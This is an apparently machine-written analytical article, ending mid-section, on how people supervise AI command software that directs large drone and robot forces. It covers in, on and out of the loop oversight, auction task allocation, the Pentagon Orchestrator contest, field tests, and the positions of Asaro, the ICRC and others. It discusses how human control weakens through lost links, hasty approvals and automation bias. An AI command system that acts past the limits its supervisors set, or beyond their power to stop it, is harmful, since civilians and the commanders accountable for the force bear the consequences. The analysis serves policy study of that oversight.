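# Human supervision of mostly robotic forces under AI command

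## What an AI command system does and where people can stand in it

An AI command system is software that takes an aim and some limits from a person, assigns tasks to many uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground robots, and revises those tasks as a fight changes. Armed forces want it because they expect to field mostly robotic forces, in which uncrewed vehicles far outnumber the people who direct them. People disagree about how closely humans should supervise such a force. Some hold that a person should approve every attack. Others would let a commander limit in advance the target types, areas, times and conditions in which the system may attack, and keep the power to intervene. A third group would have people state the aims and leave the conduct of the battle to the system.

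Demand for the software comes more from a shortage of people than of machines. "Uncrewed" systems still need large crews on the ground. Spider's Web's *Rój dronów ma myśleć. Nie trzeba będzie sterować każdym dronem z osobna* (2026), an article on a Polish technology site, lists the operators, analysts, technicians, mission planners and communications staff behind any large drone system. With older strike drones, keeping one aircraft on constant watch over one area took an enormous staff. An army can staff ten drones this way, but hardly ten thousand, so the Pentagon wants one operator or a small team to supervise a much larger group of machines.

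### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for supervision refer to a loop, the cycle in which a machine senses something, selects an action and carries it out. With a human in the loop, the machine may not attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or redirect it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and no person can intervene in time.

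Suppose a drone's camera software has classified a truck as military. With a human in the loop, the drone circles until a supervisor (a person who watches the AI command system and may approve, change or stop its orders) approves the attack. With a human on the loop, the drone begins its attack run, and the supervisor has perhaps twenty seconds to call it off. If the supervisor is distracted and does nothing, the truck is hit only in the second case. With a human out of the loop, nobody can stop the attack in time, either because the commander wanted it that way or because the radio link has dropped. A human is also out of the loop if the stop command reaches the drone only after impact, even if the designers intended otherwise.

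These labels can apply to a single weapon or to the software that directs a whole force, and people often confuse the two. Much of the autonomy that armies now buy is built into a single weapon. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026) describes the Archer AI, a small attack drone from the California company Neros. According to Neros, the drone can fly itself the last stretch to a target the operator has selected, even when jamming has cut the radio link. The Pentagon has ordered 14,000 drones from the company.

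Autonomy in command instead concerns which vehicle goes where, in what order, and what it observes or attacks. An army can have either kind of autonomy without the other. Human dispatchers could send out Archers one at a time without command software, and a command system could assign tasks to drones that human pilots fly by hand. A person who approves each Archer strike is in the loop for that weapon, but may have had no part in deciding to put the drone over this road and leave the next one unwatched.

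### From an order to a task

Suppose a commander gives this order: "Keep enemy vehicles from crossing the river before dark, do not attack inside the two villages on the near bank, and save half the batteries for the night."

Soldiers call such an order commander's intent. It briefly states the aim, priorities and constraints of an operation and leaves the method to subordinates. The Pentagon is running a contest, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge, for software that can take orders in this form. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then head of the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, asked for systems that accept plain language expressing "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities".

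Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes sample orders from the guidance to companies, and these leave very different amounts to the machine. "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" leaves it almost nothing to decide. An order to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo" is much more open, because someone or something has to decide what counts as a threat and what the vehicles do once one has crossed. A person has the widest choice when giving the order and can set what the force is for, what it may attack and what it must leave alone, but the software will have to fill in whatever the commander leaves out.

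The software then turns the words into things a machine can check. The villages become outlines on a map, "before dark" becomes a clock time, and "enemy vehicles" becomes a list of shapes that the camera software can recognise, with a minimum confidence score for a match. The software also breaks the aim into the tasks of watching the bridge, watching the ford and looking at the farm where trucks could hide. Each conversion involves a judgment, such as whether a farm at the edge of the village belongs to it or whether a tractor with a trailer counts as a vehicle. A supervisor can easily correct a bad reading at this stage, before anything has moved, provided that the interface displays the translated order and somebody reads it. Every later step depends on that reading, so a supervisor who approves an attack "outside the village" at four o'clock is relying on an outline that the software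 drew at noon.

Next comes the division of the work among the vehicles. Engineers have several methods for this, and an auction is among the easiest to follow. Each vehicle computes what a task would cost it, in flying time, battery charge or risk, and submits that cost as a bid. The lowest bid wins the task. The vehicles then bid again for what remains, counting only the extra cost on top of the work they have already won. If C(S) is the flying time of a drone's shortest route through a set of tasks S, its bid for a new task t is

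bid = C(S ∪ {t}) − C(S).

With two drones, A and B, and the three tasks at the river, the bids in minutes might run like this:

| Round | Bridge | Ford | Farm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 4, B 9 | A 6, B 8 | A 7, B 5 | A takes the bridge |
| 2 | assigned | A 3, B 8 | A 10, B 5 | A takes the ford |
| 3 | assigned | assigned | A 9, B 5 | B takes the farm |

Drone A's bid for the ford falls from six minutes to three after the first round, because the ford lies three minutes beyond the bridge and A is going to the bridge anyway. The whole plan takes twelve minutes of flying. This kind of auction does not always find the plan with the least flying time, but computers can run it quickly for many vehicles and rerun it whenever something changes.

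People seldom pick the winners in such a scheme, but they influence the result by defining cost. Suppose the leg between the bridge and the ford passes low over one of the villages, and a staff officer has put a penalty of ten minutes on any such leg. Drone A's bid for the ford rises from 3 to 13. B takes the farm for 5 and then the ford for another 9, so the plan takes eighteen minutes of flying instead of twelve. Because of the penalty, which the officer may have set weeks before the battle, B goes to the ford instead of A. Setting the penalty was a human decision about risk to civilians, though the supervisor on duty would have trouble recognising it as one.

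When the vehicles fly the plan made without the penalty, the software compares their reports with the order. Drone B, over the farm, sends back a blurred picture of a vehicle with a long tube on its roof, and the system proposes an attack. Drone A, which we can assume has the better camera, is nine minutes away at the ford because it made the lowest bid to go there. The supervisor can approve the attack, refuse it or ask for a closer look from A, but the vehicle may have left before A arrives. The supervisor is formally free to choose, but the second round of the auction, when nobody was thinking about an attack, already fixed what the supervisor can see and how long there is to look at it.

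The radio link limits the choice further. Under the guidance that Breaking Defense quotes, the Orchestrator must work with intermittent connections and may later have to run on hardware in the field with no link to a data centre. It must also show accurately which vehicles the operator can still reach, to prevent "false assumptions of control". For example, a supervisor might see drone B's symbol on the map and assume that B would obey a command to stop, when B has been out of contact for two minutes and the symbol marks its last known position.

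If an enemy shoots down B, its tasks go back to auction and the surviving vehicles bid for them. Spider's Web describes projects at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that would not need a central auctioneer. The machines would form teams and divide tasks among themselves, and when one is destroyed or loses contact, the rest would rebuild the plan without waiting for detailed orders. This makes military sense, because an enemy could otherwise paralyse the whole force by destroying a single command post.

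Distributing the plan across many vehicles makes supervision harder. A central planner gives people one place to inspect the plan and stop it. When each vehicle holds a piece of the plan, a drone that has drifted out of radio range may still be acting on a version that the others have dropped. People can decide beforehand which changes need their approval. A commander might let scouts swap places freely but require human approval before any vehicle with a warhead gets a new target. This rule still leaves a gap, because the scouts that move without approval supply the pictures the human will use to decide.

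### What the image of a loop hides

At the river, one supervisor approved or refused the strike at the farm, could have recalled drone A but had no reason to, and never saw the cost settings. No single label describes all three roles. In *Humanwashing*, a title that plays on "greenwashing", Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that the loop vocabulary obscures such arrangements more than it describes them. They criticize the use of "human in the loop" as a mark of safety on AI decision systems.

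The phrase "in the loop" blurs two meanings. A colleague who keeps someone in the loop passes on information and mostly expects no action. An engineer's control loop carries instructions back to the machine, so a person in that loop has to make decisions. "On the loop" usually means that a human could intervene but does not have to, which leaves it largely unclear who controls what.

Their argument applies only partly to military robots. They are mainly concerned with systems that produce judgments, in medicine or finance for instance, and they grant that the remote supervision of robots has always involved a real loop, with sensor readings going one way and instructions the other. A drone flown by a pilot fits that description well. An AI command system, though, both controls robots and makes decisions. Each vehicle's flight has its control loop, but the allocation of tasks looks much more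 like the systems they criticise, because information arrives from many places and the resulting plan does not go back to each of them for correction.

Their distinction is useful for reading official statements. In the Orchestrator announcement, Donovan called the human "the ethical decision maker" and wanted that person always to understand what the system is doing and why. That is a promise of information, but a person can fully understand an attack and still be unable to stop it in time. Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL with a leading role in the Pentagon's drone programmes, later said the same software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". That description fits both an operator who approves every strike and one who gives a single order in the morning.

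Wilson and colleagues suggest more specific questions, which work well for command software. Does the machine act unless someone stops it, or does it wait for an instruction? Does it make its suggestion before or after the person has formed a view? What can the person see, when can they step in, and does stepping in change the outcome? The three degrees of oversight are still a useful shorthand, as long as it is clear which decision each one describes.

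### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The Pentagon is trying to buy software that handles every step from a spoken order to a moving vehicle. The Defense Innovation Unit, its office for dealing with commercial technology firms, opened the Orchestrator contest on 13 January 2026 with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the Navy, offering up to $100 million in prizes. The unit wants software that takes a commander's intent by voice, text or touch and turns it into instructions for air, land and sea vehicles of any make. According to Breaking Defense, the goal is for an ordinary servicemember with no special training to be able to command a whole group of machines.

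The contest runs in rounds called sprints, and a company that fails one drops out. Companies had to be ready to start testing within ten days of hearing that they had been accepted. The early work involves only software, and real vehicles come later. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* reports, from a Pentagon description, that later stages cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", which presumably includes the strike itself. A company that joins to work on moving boats around is therefore competing for a contract that may also include work close to the use of force.

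The same newspaper report, written by Bloomberg, concerns OpenAI, which was in that position. OpenAI did not enter the contest itself, but two defence companies that the Pentagon selected had included its open-source model in their bids. A spokesperson called OpenAI's involvement cursory. Two people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or deciding on targets. In one bid, led by the contractor Applied Intuition, another firm, Noda AI, was to supply the orchestration software that controls the drones. However, a diagram in that bid placed OpenAI's software inside a box labelled "Orchestrator", between the human operator and the machines.

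Some defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should be limited to translation and should not control the drones' behaviour. They had reason to worry, since language models sometimes produce confident output with no basis in fact. But at the river, the translation step determined where the village ended and what counted as an enemy vehicle. A model that never selects a target can still change what the force may attack by misreading one clause of an order. The restriction is useful because it would keep the model from directly controlling an attack, but a person would still need to read the translated order before the vehicles act on it.

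Other developers make no such distinction. The start-up Scout AI sells a product called the Fury Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* describes how it works, based on the company's account. Fury's model takes camera images and words as input and outputs actions. When told to "find the red vehicle", it works out how to do so, sends other drones ahead to scout if it cannot see the vehicle, and changes its plan along the way. In this design one kind of model handles interpretation, planning and behaviour, so there may be no natural pause in which a supervisor could check the interpretation before planning begins.

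The contest was supposed to take about six months. On 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the department announced that it had "advanced" the programme. The announcement, as it appears in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), contains no results; the department will publish those when the contest ends. According to the trade site ExecutiveGov, evaluators have tested each entry live and weighed whether it lightens the operator's workload and can integrate different kinds of vehicle. These are sensible criteria, but they don't measure how often an operator noticed that the software had misinterpreted an order, and a system can cut workload very effectively by prompting people less often.

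### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The organisation that would use such software does not exist yet. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with powers like those of a military service, to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives 1 October 2027 as the target date and reports that the department will ask Congress for legislation.

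Lawyers writing in the National Law Review said the command "remains a concept." The president could establish it under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. But its commander would need Senate confirmation, and the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth described may require a new statute. The Senate Armed Services Committee had drafted its own version, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with a separate budget line and somewhat weaker purchasing powers. As of early October, only the committee's bill contained it.

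Until then, a transitional effort called Project Agincourt is doing the work under Strasiser and Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit. It is meant to bring soldiers, engineers and companies into short cycles of building and testing, and to base the Pentagon's purchases on results in the field. Hegseth said that realistic exercises and, "when possible", combat would serve as the test, according to Navy Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). West and Strasiser repeated the point in a letter of 19 October. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* notes that the letter does not specify when operational testing will begin.

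The individual services are moving ahead without waiting for the new command. According to a National Law Review summary, the Army issued guidance on 1 October to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and missile systems, breaching machines and reconnaissance systems by the 2028 fiscal year.

These plans concern money, careers and organisation. A separate rule, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, governs how much a person must supervise. It calls for appropriate levels of human judgment but does not require approval of each engagement (one use of force against one target). Still, the purchasing model affects supervision indirectly. If performance in exercises and combat determines which systems get money, then funding depends heavily on what the testers count as performance. A system that waits for human approval may well score worse on speed than one that does not, and the wrong attacks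 it avoids are hard to count.

### What developers have demonstrated

Public demonstrations cover several links of the chain, mostly with a few vehicles. *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks* (Terrill, 2026) describes one, based on the companies' statement. On 8 October 2026, engineers from Honeywell Aerospace flew two aircraft with software from the defence company Shield AI. In this demonstration of finding and handing over, a scout aircraft detected, identified and tracked a target, then passed the information to a second aircraft, which flew to the target by itself, delivered a payload and returned to base.

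Shield AI has also reported a test in Oklahoma that comes closer to command. According to the account repeated in RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ впервые управлял боевыми дронами в системе роя*, the crew loaded only a general mission plan before take-off. A long-endurance V-BAT drone served as an airborne radio relay for fast Hornet attack drones from another manufacturer. As new information came in, the software recalculated their courses and reassigned targets between them in flight, without human intervention. If the account is right, the reassignment step worked across two types of vehicle that were not designed to work together.

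The most instructive case is a Pentagon test on 8 January 2026, the first in a series named Swarm Forge, because accounts differ on whether a human or the AI chose the targets. One leader drone and three attack drones struck three mock tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit". But Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the group, told Breaking Defense that a single human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI.

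In Auterion's account, a person chose the targets and the machine decided how to destroy them, whereas in the narrator's, the machine did both. The two statements could both be true if the leader drone located targets that a person had already chosen, or if the narrator was describing a later version.

What appears to be the same test used live ammunition, according to Chip.pl's *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026). Auterion's software runs as an application on each drone, and the company designed every drone to continue its task if it loses all contact with the operator. Losing the signal mid-attack therefore reduces human oversight, because the operator who designated the target and was watching the approach can no longer call off the attack. Lorenz Meier, Auterion's chief executive, took the test as proof that the customer trusts the system enough to put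 live warheads on drones that nobody directly controls. The test does prove this, but one successful run cannot settle how far the system deserves that trust.

Nearly all of this comes from the companies that sell the software or the department that is buying it, and a staged demonstration mainly shows that something can work. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches high-stakes AI drone swarm challenge*, written early in the contest, judged that true military swarming was not yet dependable in battle, and noted that the drone light shows people often cite follow pre-programmed routes under central control. Chip.pl reports that drones with Auterion's software already take part in AI-assisted attacks in Ukraine, but in early 2026 the company still expected its coordinated swarm to debut in combat in the coming months. In the public record, having one person command a large mixed fleet under jamming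 and enemy fire is still only a goal.

### An example with 400 robots

The arguments about supervision depend on quantities, so this example uses an invented force of 300 aerial robots and 100 ground robots. An AI command system gives them a total of 2,000 tasks an hour, or five per robot. Of those tasks, 60 are proposals to attack. Three supervisors oversee the whole force.

Proposals to attack therefore arrive at an average of one a minute. With humans in the loop, each proposal waits for a supervisor's decision. If the three supervisors share the work evenly, each has to decide one case every three minutes. With humans on the loop, each attack goes ahead unless one of the three steps in. With humans out of the loop, the supervisors set the aim and the limits beforehand and learn afterwards what the force did.

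The other 1,940 tasks are orders to look, move, relay a signal or go back to recharge. They come at about 32 a minute, too fast for three people to consider one by one under any of these arrangements. One of them sends the good camera to the ford a few minutes before something appears at the farm.

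## The case for a human decision on every attack

Some people would require a human decision before each of the 60 attacks in that example. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued for this at length. In 2009 he and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which called for talks on banning armed autonomous robots. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) proposed a treaty whose central principle is that nobody may take human lives without an informed and considered human decision about those lives "in each and every use of force".

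He does not think it is enough for a person to press a button. He says that a poorly trained person who must quickly confirm each target streamed to a screen "may be no better than an automaton". The person needs time to deliberate, proper training and enough information, and must answer for the decision. This is much more than "human in the loop" implies. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, objects to that phrase for much the same reason, complaining that it sets no minimum quality for what the human contributes.

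Asaro's principle also rules out most forms of human-on-the-loop supervision. The US Air Force divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Asaro calls a weapon system autonomous if it carries out the "target" or "engage" step without direct human control, even if somebody is watching. His definition covers command software too. If a distant computer uses a surveillance drone's pictures to launch a missile from somewhere else, and no person intervenes, he counts the computer, the drone and the missile together as one autonomous weapon system.

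### Approving an engagement and judging an attack

People often confuse the demand that a person approve every engagement with the demand that a person judge every attack. Approving an engagement means saying yes to a particular strike on a particular target at that moment, while one judgment about an attack may cover several engagements. If a commander sees a column of tanks on an empty road and releases twelve drones against it, one judgment covers all twelve strikes, and nobody has to approve each strike separately.

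Asaro wants a human decision on each use of force, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asks for human judgment about each attack. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) covers weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention after someone activates them. Lawyers disagree about whether everything such a weapon does after activation counts as one attack. The ICRC counts one attack per target, even if the weapon hits it several times, but holds that all these attacks begin when a person activates the weapon. At that moment the commander must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time until it shuts down.

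A commander can therefore judge many engagements in one sitting, but must answer for strikes on targets that nobody has seen yet. The ICRC thinks people can do this only under tight limits. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. All other autonomous weapons could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where no civilians are present. The treaty would limit how long they operate, over what area and against how many targets. A person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time, and where that isn't feasible they would need a mechanism to destroy or disable themselves. Anews reports that the ICRC repeated its call for the two bans in November 2026, after states meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two years working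 on an instrument that may or may not be binding.

The campaigners' position is close to the ICRC's. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) calls for meaningful human control over all use of force, which means that people must understand that force and be able to direct it. Human Rights Watch would ban autonomous weapons that lack such control and those that target people. It lists possible elements of control for other autonomous weapons, including operators who understand the system, reliable and predictable technology, a power to intervene, and limits on area, time and types of target, but not approval of each engagement.

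Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that Human Rights Watch helped to found, worries about the period after activation in which a weapon can apply force "without any additional human approval" (*Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). This concern resembles Asaro's demand, but the treaty outlined in the coalition's *Our policies* would ban only some weapons with such a period and regulate others. It would ban any that target people, even under human control, and any whose area, duration or type of target could change during an operation without human approval. An AI command system is meant to revise plans during an operation, so the second ban could affect it directly.

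Asaro's rule is stricter than the ICRC's about when a person must decide, and it also covers software that only recommends targets, which the ICRC does not count as an autonomous weapon. An army could therefore avoid the treaty the ICRC proposes by having a supervisor approve each recommendation in three seconds, though the existing laws of war would still apply. Under Asaro's principle, such an approval wouldn't count as a decision. Human Rights Watch also warns about this software, because it relies on the same processing of sensor data as autonomous weapons and may not show how it arrived at a target.

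### Context that nobody can fix in advance

The most practical reason for keeping a person in the decision is that the rules on whom a force may attack take judgement to apply. They protect civilians, as well as soldiers who have surrendered or whose wounds have left them defenceless. Whether a particular person is protected depends on what that person is doing and why, and the answer can change within seconds. Nobody can list all the relevant signs before launch in a form that a sensor could match, so someone who understands the situation has to decide.

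The ICRC gives several examples. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it and fire. A white flag is ambiguous because some countries, including France and Belgium, take it as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, take it as a wish to talk. A civilian truck that an army has requisitioned to carry troops to the front is a lawful target only while it is used that way, and a truck of the same shape may be full of families fleeing the fighting.

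A civilian's legal protection can also depend on motive. Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting, and Asaro describes the ICRC's three tests for direct participation. The act must be likely to do enough harm, it must do that harm in one causal step, and its purpose must be to help one side against the other. A civilian who steals rifles from an army base to sell for private gain is still protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy is not, even though a camera would record the same theft in both cases. Asaro contrasts such legal judgments with chess, where computers succeeded because the rules can be applied without interpretation.

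This argument is strong for people and trucks but much weaker for warships, which remain military objects whatever their crews are doing, so a commander can safely decide more about them beforehand. The ICRC draws the same conclusion and would limit autonomous attacks to targets whose status is likely to stay the same between the weapon's activation and its strike. The variety of contexts is not enough to support Asaro's broader conclusion that a person must decide on every use of lethal force.

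The argument also relies on a prediction about engineering. Human Rights Watch thinks it implausible that machines could ever make these judgments as the law requires, but better software could prove it wrong. People at a distance also struggle to judge context. A supervisor who sees only drone B's blurred picture from the river can tell no better than the software whether the tube on the vehicle's roof is a rocket launcher or a drainpipe. The supervisor improves the decision only by knowing more than the software, perhaps from having watched the farm for an hour or talked to a nearby patrol, so the argument supports requiring better information as much as requiring human approval.

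### Killing without a person's decision

Human Rights Watch would object to letting software kill even if it could recognise every surrender correctly. It holds that every person has inherent worth, and that respecting this worth requires whoever takes a life to be able to understand its value. A machine is not alive and cannot understand this. It matches heat, shape or movement against a profile, which reduces the person to data points. Killing someone on a machine's decision therefore violates their dignity, whether they are a civilian or an enemy soldier whom a human could lawfully have shot.

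Asaro reaches a similar conclusion from an argument about courts. He understands due process as the right to question how a rule applies to one's own case and to appeal to human understanding. Replacing judges with a program would take that right away, even if the program made fewer mistakes. He applies the same reasoning to decisions to kill, so his objection does not depend on how well a machine performs. Kahn (2022) calls this view "Prohibitionism" and prefers a different approach, but grants that its premises are intuitive.

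Others who appeal to dignity have had somewhat different cases in mind. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, called the use of force by unmanned systems an "affront to human dignity", but he was discussing police work, as is clear from the ICRC blog post that quotes him, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018). The ICRC's own published position (2022) raises ethical concern about replacing human decisions on life and death with sensors and software. The ICRC's later legal paper mostly leaves ethics aside and bases the proposed ban on anti-personnel weapons largely on the risk of unlawful killing.

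Artillery and mines pose a problem for the dignity argument. Gunners fire at a square on a map because they believe enemy soldiers are there, usually without knowing who or how many. A mine kills whoever steps on it, perhaps years after it was laid. If killing people whom nobody has individually chosen violates their dignity, armies have been doing this on a huge scale for a very long time, and autonomous weapons are no different in this respect. Sharkey (2018) accepts that other weapons also compromise dignity and finds the concept ambiguous, and so advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on it alone. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* evidently gives dignity priority, but also raises strategic objections such as arms races and military ones such as failures that spread at machine speed.

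A defender of the argument can answer that an officer can make a decision about people's lives without knowing their names or seeing their faces. An artillery officer decides that the people in a particular square may be killed now, for a particular purpose, and can later be asked why. But when an officer sends out robots to hunt soldiers for six hours, the officer approves only a description of the targets, and sensor readings later determine which people are killed, where and when.

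The defender has to concede that mines do kill without anyone's decision. Asaro lists them among the precursors of autonomous weapons, and the ICRC calls them rudimentary autonomous weapons. A large majority of states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, so opponents of autonomous weapons can fairly cite mines as a precedent for a treaty. Mines are a poorer precedent for the dignity argument, because states banned them mainly for killing civilians and soldiers alike.

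The answer about artillery is strong for a long search over a wide area but weak for a short one. If an officer has just seen soldiers in a trench and sends a drone to search it for two minutes, that decision is about as close to the deaths as an order to shell the trench would be. Dignity is therefore a stronger reason to require a human decision near the time and place of the killing than to require separate approval of each strike.

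The ICRC would let an autonomous weapon attack a tank under strict conditions, although the crew inside would die because the vehicle matched a profile. This position makes sense if the worry is about context, because a tank stays a military target from one hour to the next. It is hard to defend on grounds of dignity alone. Asaro's principle concerns human lives wherever they are, so it protects the crew as well.

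### A person who can refuse

Supporters of human decisions also expect them to prevent some killing. Most people are reluctant to kill, and someone who personally approves an attack knows they may have to explain it. Some will hold back even when their orders allow them to fire. Software feels no reluctance and cannot be held accountable, so a force that attacks without human decisions loses this restraint. Human Rights Watch, discussing the police, cites the "natural inhibition of humans not to kill or hurt fellow human beings". It also admits that a machine would not act out of fear or anger, as people do.

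Permission from superiors and dull routine already make violence easier to commit. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons strengthen both effects and wear down the moral limits of the people who use them. The river example contains a mild case of this. A pilot who sees a child beside a truck may refuse to fire, but the staff officer who set the penalty for flying low over the village did not see a child and was not deciding whether to fire.

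Asaro also argues from the chain of command. A commander can delegate a decision about force to a subordinate but must oversee that person, who becomes responsible for the decision. A machine cannot bear responsibility, so in his view nobody may delegate the decision to one. Determining who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people is a separate legal problem.

The usual objection is that human soldiers panic, take revenge and shoot too early because they are afraid of dying. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would block any action it classified as a violation of the laws of war. He also pointed out that a robot can sacrifice itself where nobody would expect a soldier to. Asaro replies that remote control already takes the soldier out of danger without automating the decision. If software became better than people at telling civilians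 from fighters, it could advise the person who decides. An army could go further and require approval from both the person and the software before any attack. That would keep most of the benefit Arkin hoped for, though every attack would still have to wait for the person's decision.

Asaro has a practical reason for wanting a rule without exceptions. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who opposed a ban, had argued that autonomy would develop in small steps, making a prohibition unworkable. Asaro thinks the small steps are the danger, because an army can take each one without much discomfort and end up with something nobody would have accepted at the start. Requiring a human decision on every attack gives the army a clear place to stop.

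How many deaths reluctance prevents is hard to know, because an attack that somebody declined to order leaves little trace. The effect must also depend on what superiors reward. Defense Secretary Hegseth advocates "maximum lethality" and has complained of "stupid rules of engagement". Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch responded that a sole focus on lethality is "inherently incompatible with civilian protection", according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. A supervisor under such a commander may find it hard to refuse. Routine also weakens restraint. Someone who has approved nineteen attacks in an hour may not think very hard about the twentieth, especially if they are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation.

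### What the 400-robot force would need

The two demands give the three supervisors different workloads. Suppose the only civilians left in the area are in some trucks on one road, and the 60 attacks proposed each hour divide as follows.

| Proposed target | Per hour | Asaro's principle | ICRC's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy robots with nobody near them | 20 | No life at stake | Limits set before launch |
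| Tanks and armoured carriers with crews | 20 | A person decides each | Limits set before launch, away from the road |
| Trucks that may carry soldiers | 8 | A person decides each | A person decides each |
| Soldiers on foot | 12 | A person decides each | A person decides each |

The first row is a reading of Asaro's principle, which concerns human lives. He left room for a treaty to exempt borderline cases such as defences against ballistic missiles. Under the first row's reading, the three supervisors have to decide 40 cases an hour. They have 180 minutes of attention between them in that hour, so each case gets four and a half minutes if they do nothing else. Under the ICRC's proposals they decide 20 cases and have nine minutes for each.

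In those minutes the supervisor has to see a current picture of the target and its surroundings, and know how old the picture is, why the software proposed the attack, who else is nearby and what the attack would achieve. The supervisor then has to decide whether the target is lawful and whether the military gain justifies the expected harm to civilians. Asaro stresses that the values being weighed are not fixed. If a good decision takes ten minutes, three people can make 18 an hour, and the other 22 targets have to wait or are not attacked. Delays are longer when proposals arrive together. If ten arrive at once and each takes four and a half minutes, the supervisors finish the last one after 18 minutes, when the target has probably moved.

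The ICRC's approach moves much of the work to the hours before launch. Before allowing autonomous attacks on tanks and enemy robots, the commander has to know who is in the area and who might enter it, how the sensors perform at night or in bad weather, and what the weapons would do if the enemy tried to deceive them. The commander then sets the area, the duration and the maximum number of engagements. If families start returning to their houses at three o'clock, the conditions for autonomous attacks no longer hold, and someone has to notice this and stop them. The 20 proposals against tanks then go back to the supervisors, who again have four and a half minutes for each case.

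Some of the other 1,940 tasks need a person's attention too. If the AI command system orders armed robots into the next valley, the commander's judgment about the first valley does not cover what they may attack in the new one. Stop Killer Robots would require human approval for this order, even though it is only an order to move.

The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm. Such swarms may behave in ways that nobody designed, and a commander may be able to predict their behaviour only as a range of probabilities. The ICRC concludes that swarms based on machine learning would probably be unlawful by nature. An army that let 400 robots divide targets among themselves would have to show that their behaviour stayed predictable before it could rely on any limits set at launch.

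## The case for limits set in advance and a power to intervene

Under a second view, a commander sets limits before launch, the 400 robots attack within those limits without needing approval for each attack, and the three supervisors watch and step in if something looks wrong. People guide only the most important choices, and the AI command system handles the rest. The ICRC also wants limits, but very tight ones, while some supporters of this view would let a force do far more on its own.

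Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, gives the usual reason in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). Approving each attack requires a working radio link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and he thinks the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. He grants exceptions, such as drones on a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy can't jam. But he says that a supervisor who approves attacks within seconds is often only "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". Asaro made a similar complaint about operators who confirm targets on a screen, and concluded that they need more time. Carey would instead have people make decisions they can consider slowly and with good information.

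### Choosing what the machine may do

Navies already work this way. Aegis is a combat system that tracks approaching aircraft and missiles and directs a warship's defences against them. The ship's commander chooses among sets of instructions, called doctrines, rather than approving every interception. These can give the system more freedom against one expected threat and less against another. A commander who expects sea-skimming missiles might let the system fire at anything small, fast and low that heads for the ship, but keep the decision about slower aircraft, which could be airliners.

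The captain can change the doctrine quickly because the equipment is on the same ship, with no radio link for an enemy to jam. The choice also leaves a record, so if the ship shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators can find out which doctrine the captain had chosen and ask why.

Carey describes a more general version by David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. The commander would give a weight to each item on a checklist drawn from the laws of war, the machine would look for the best plan under those weights, and a log would record who set them. This would reveal settings like the staff officer's penalty for flying low over a village, which sent drone B to the ford in the river example.

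A weight is weaker than a limit, though. The penalty kept drone A away from the village only because B had a lower bid for the ford. If B's bid had been 15 minutes instead of 9, A would have won with 13 and flown over the village. A limit rules out that leg however high the other bids are. The law requires commanders to weigh expected harm to civilians against military gain, so they can't avoid some trade-offs of this kind. But they may never aim an attack at civilians, whatever the gain, so that rule has to be a limit.

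Carey doubts that choosing a doctrine would be enough for a large force of attack drones. A warship moves slowly, mostly defends itself and has a large crew for the number of weapons aboard. But an attack drone may pass over an inhabited village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground in one flight. Instructions cautious enough for the village would needlessly restrict it over the empty ground, and changing them mid-flight requires a radio link that the drone may not have.

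### Tying the limits to the map

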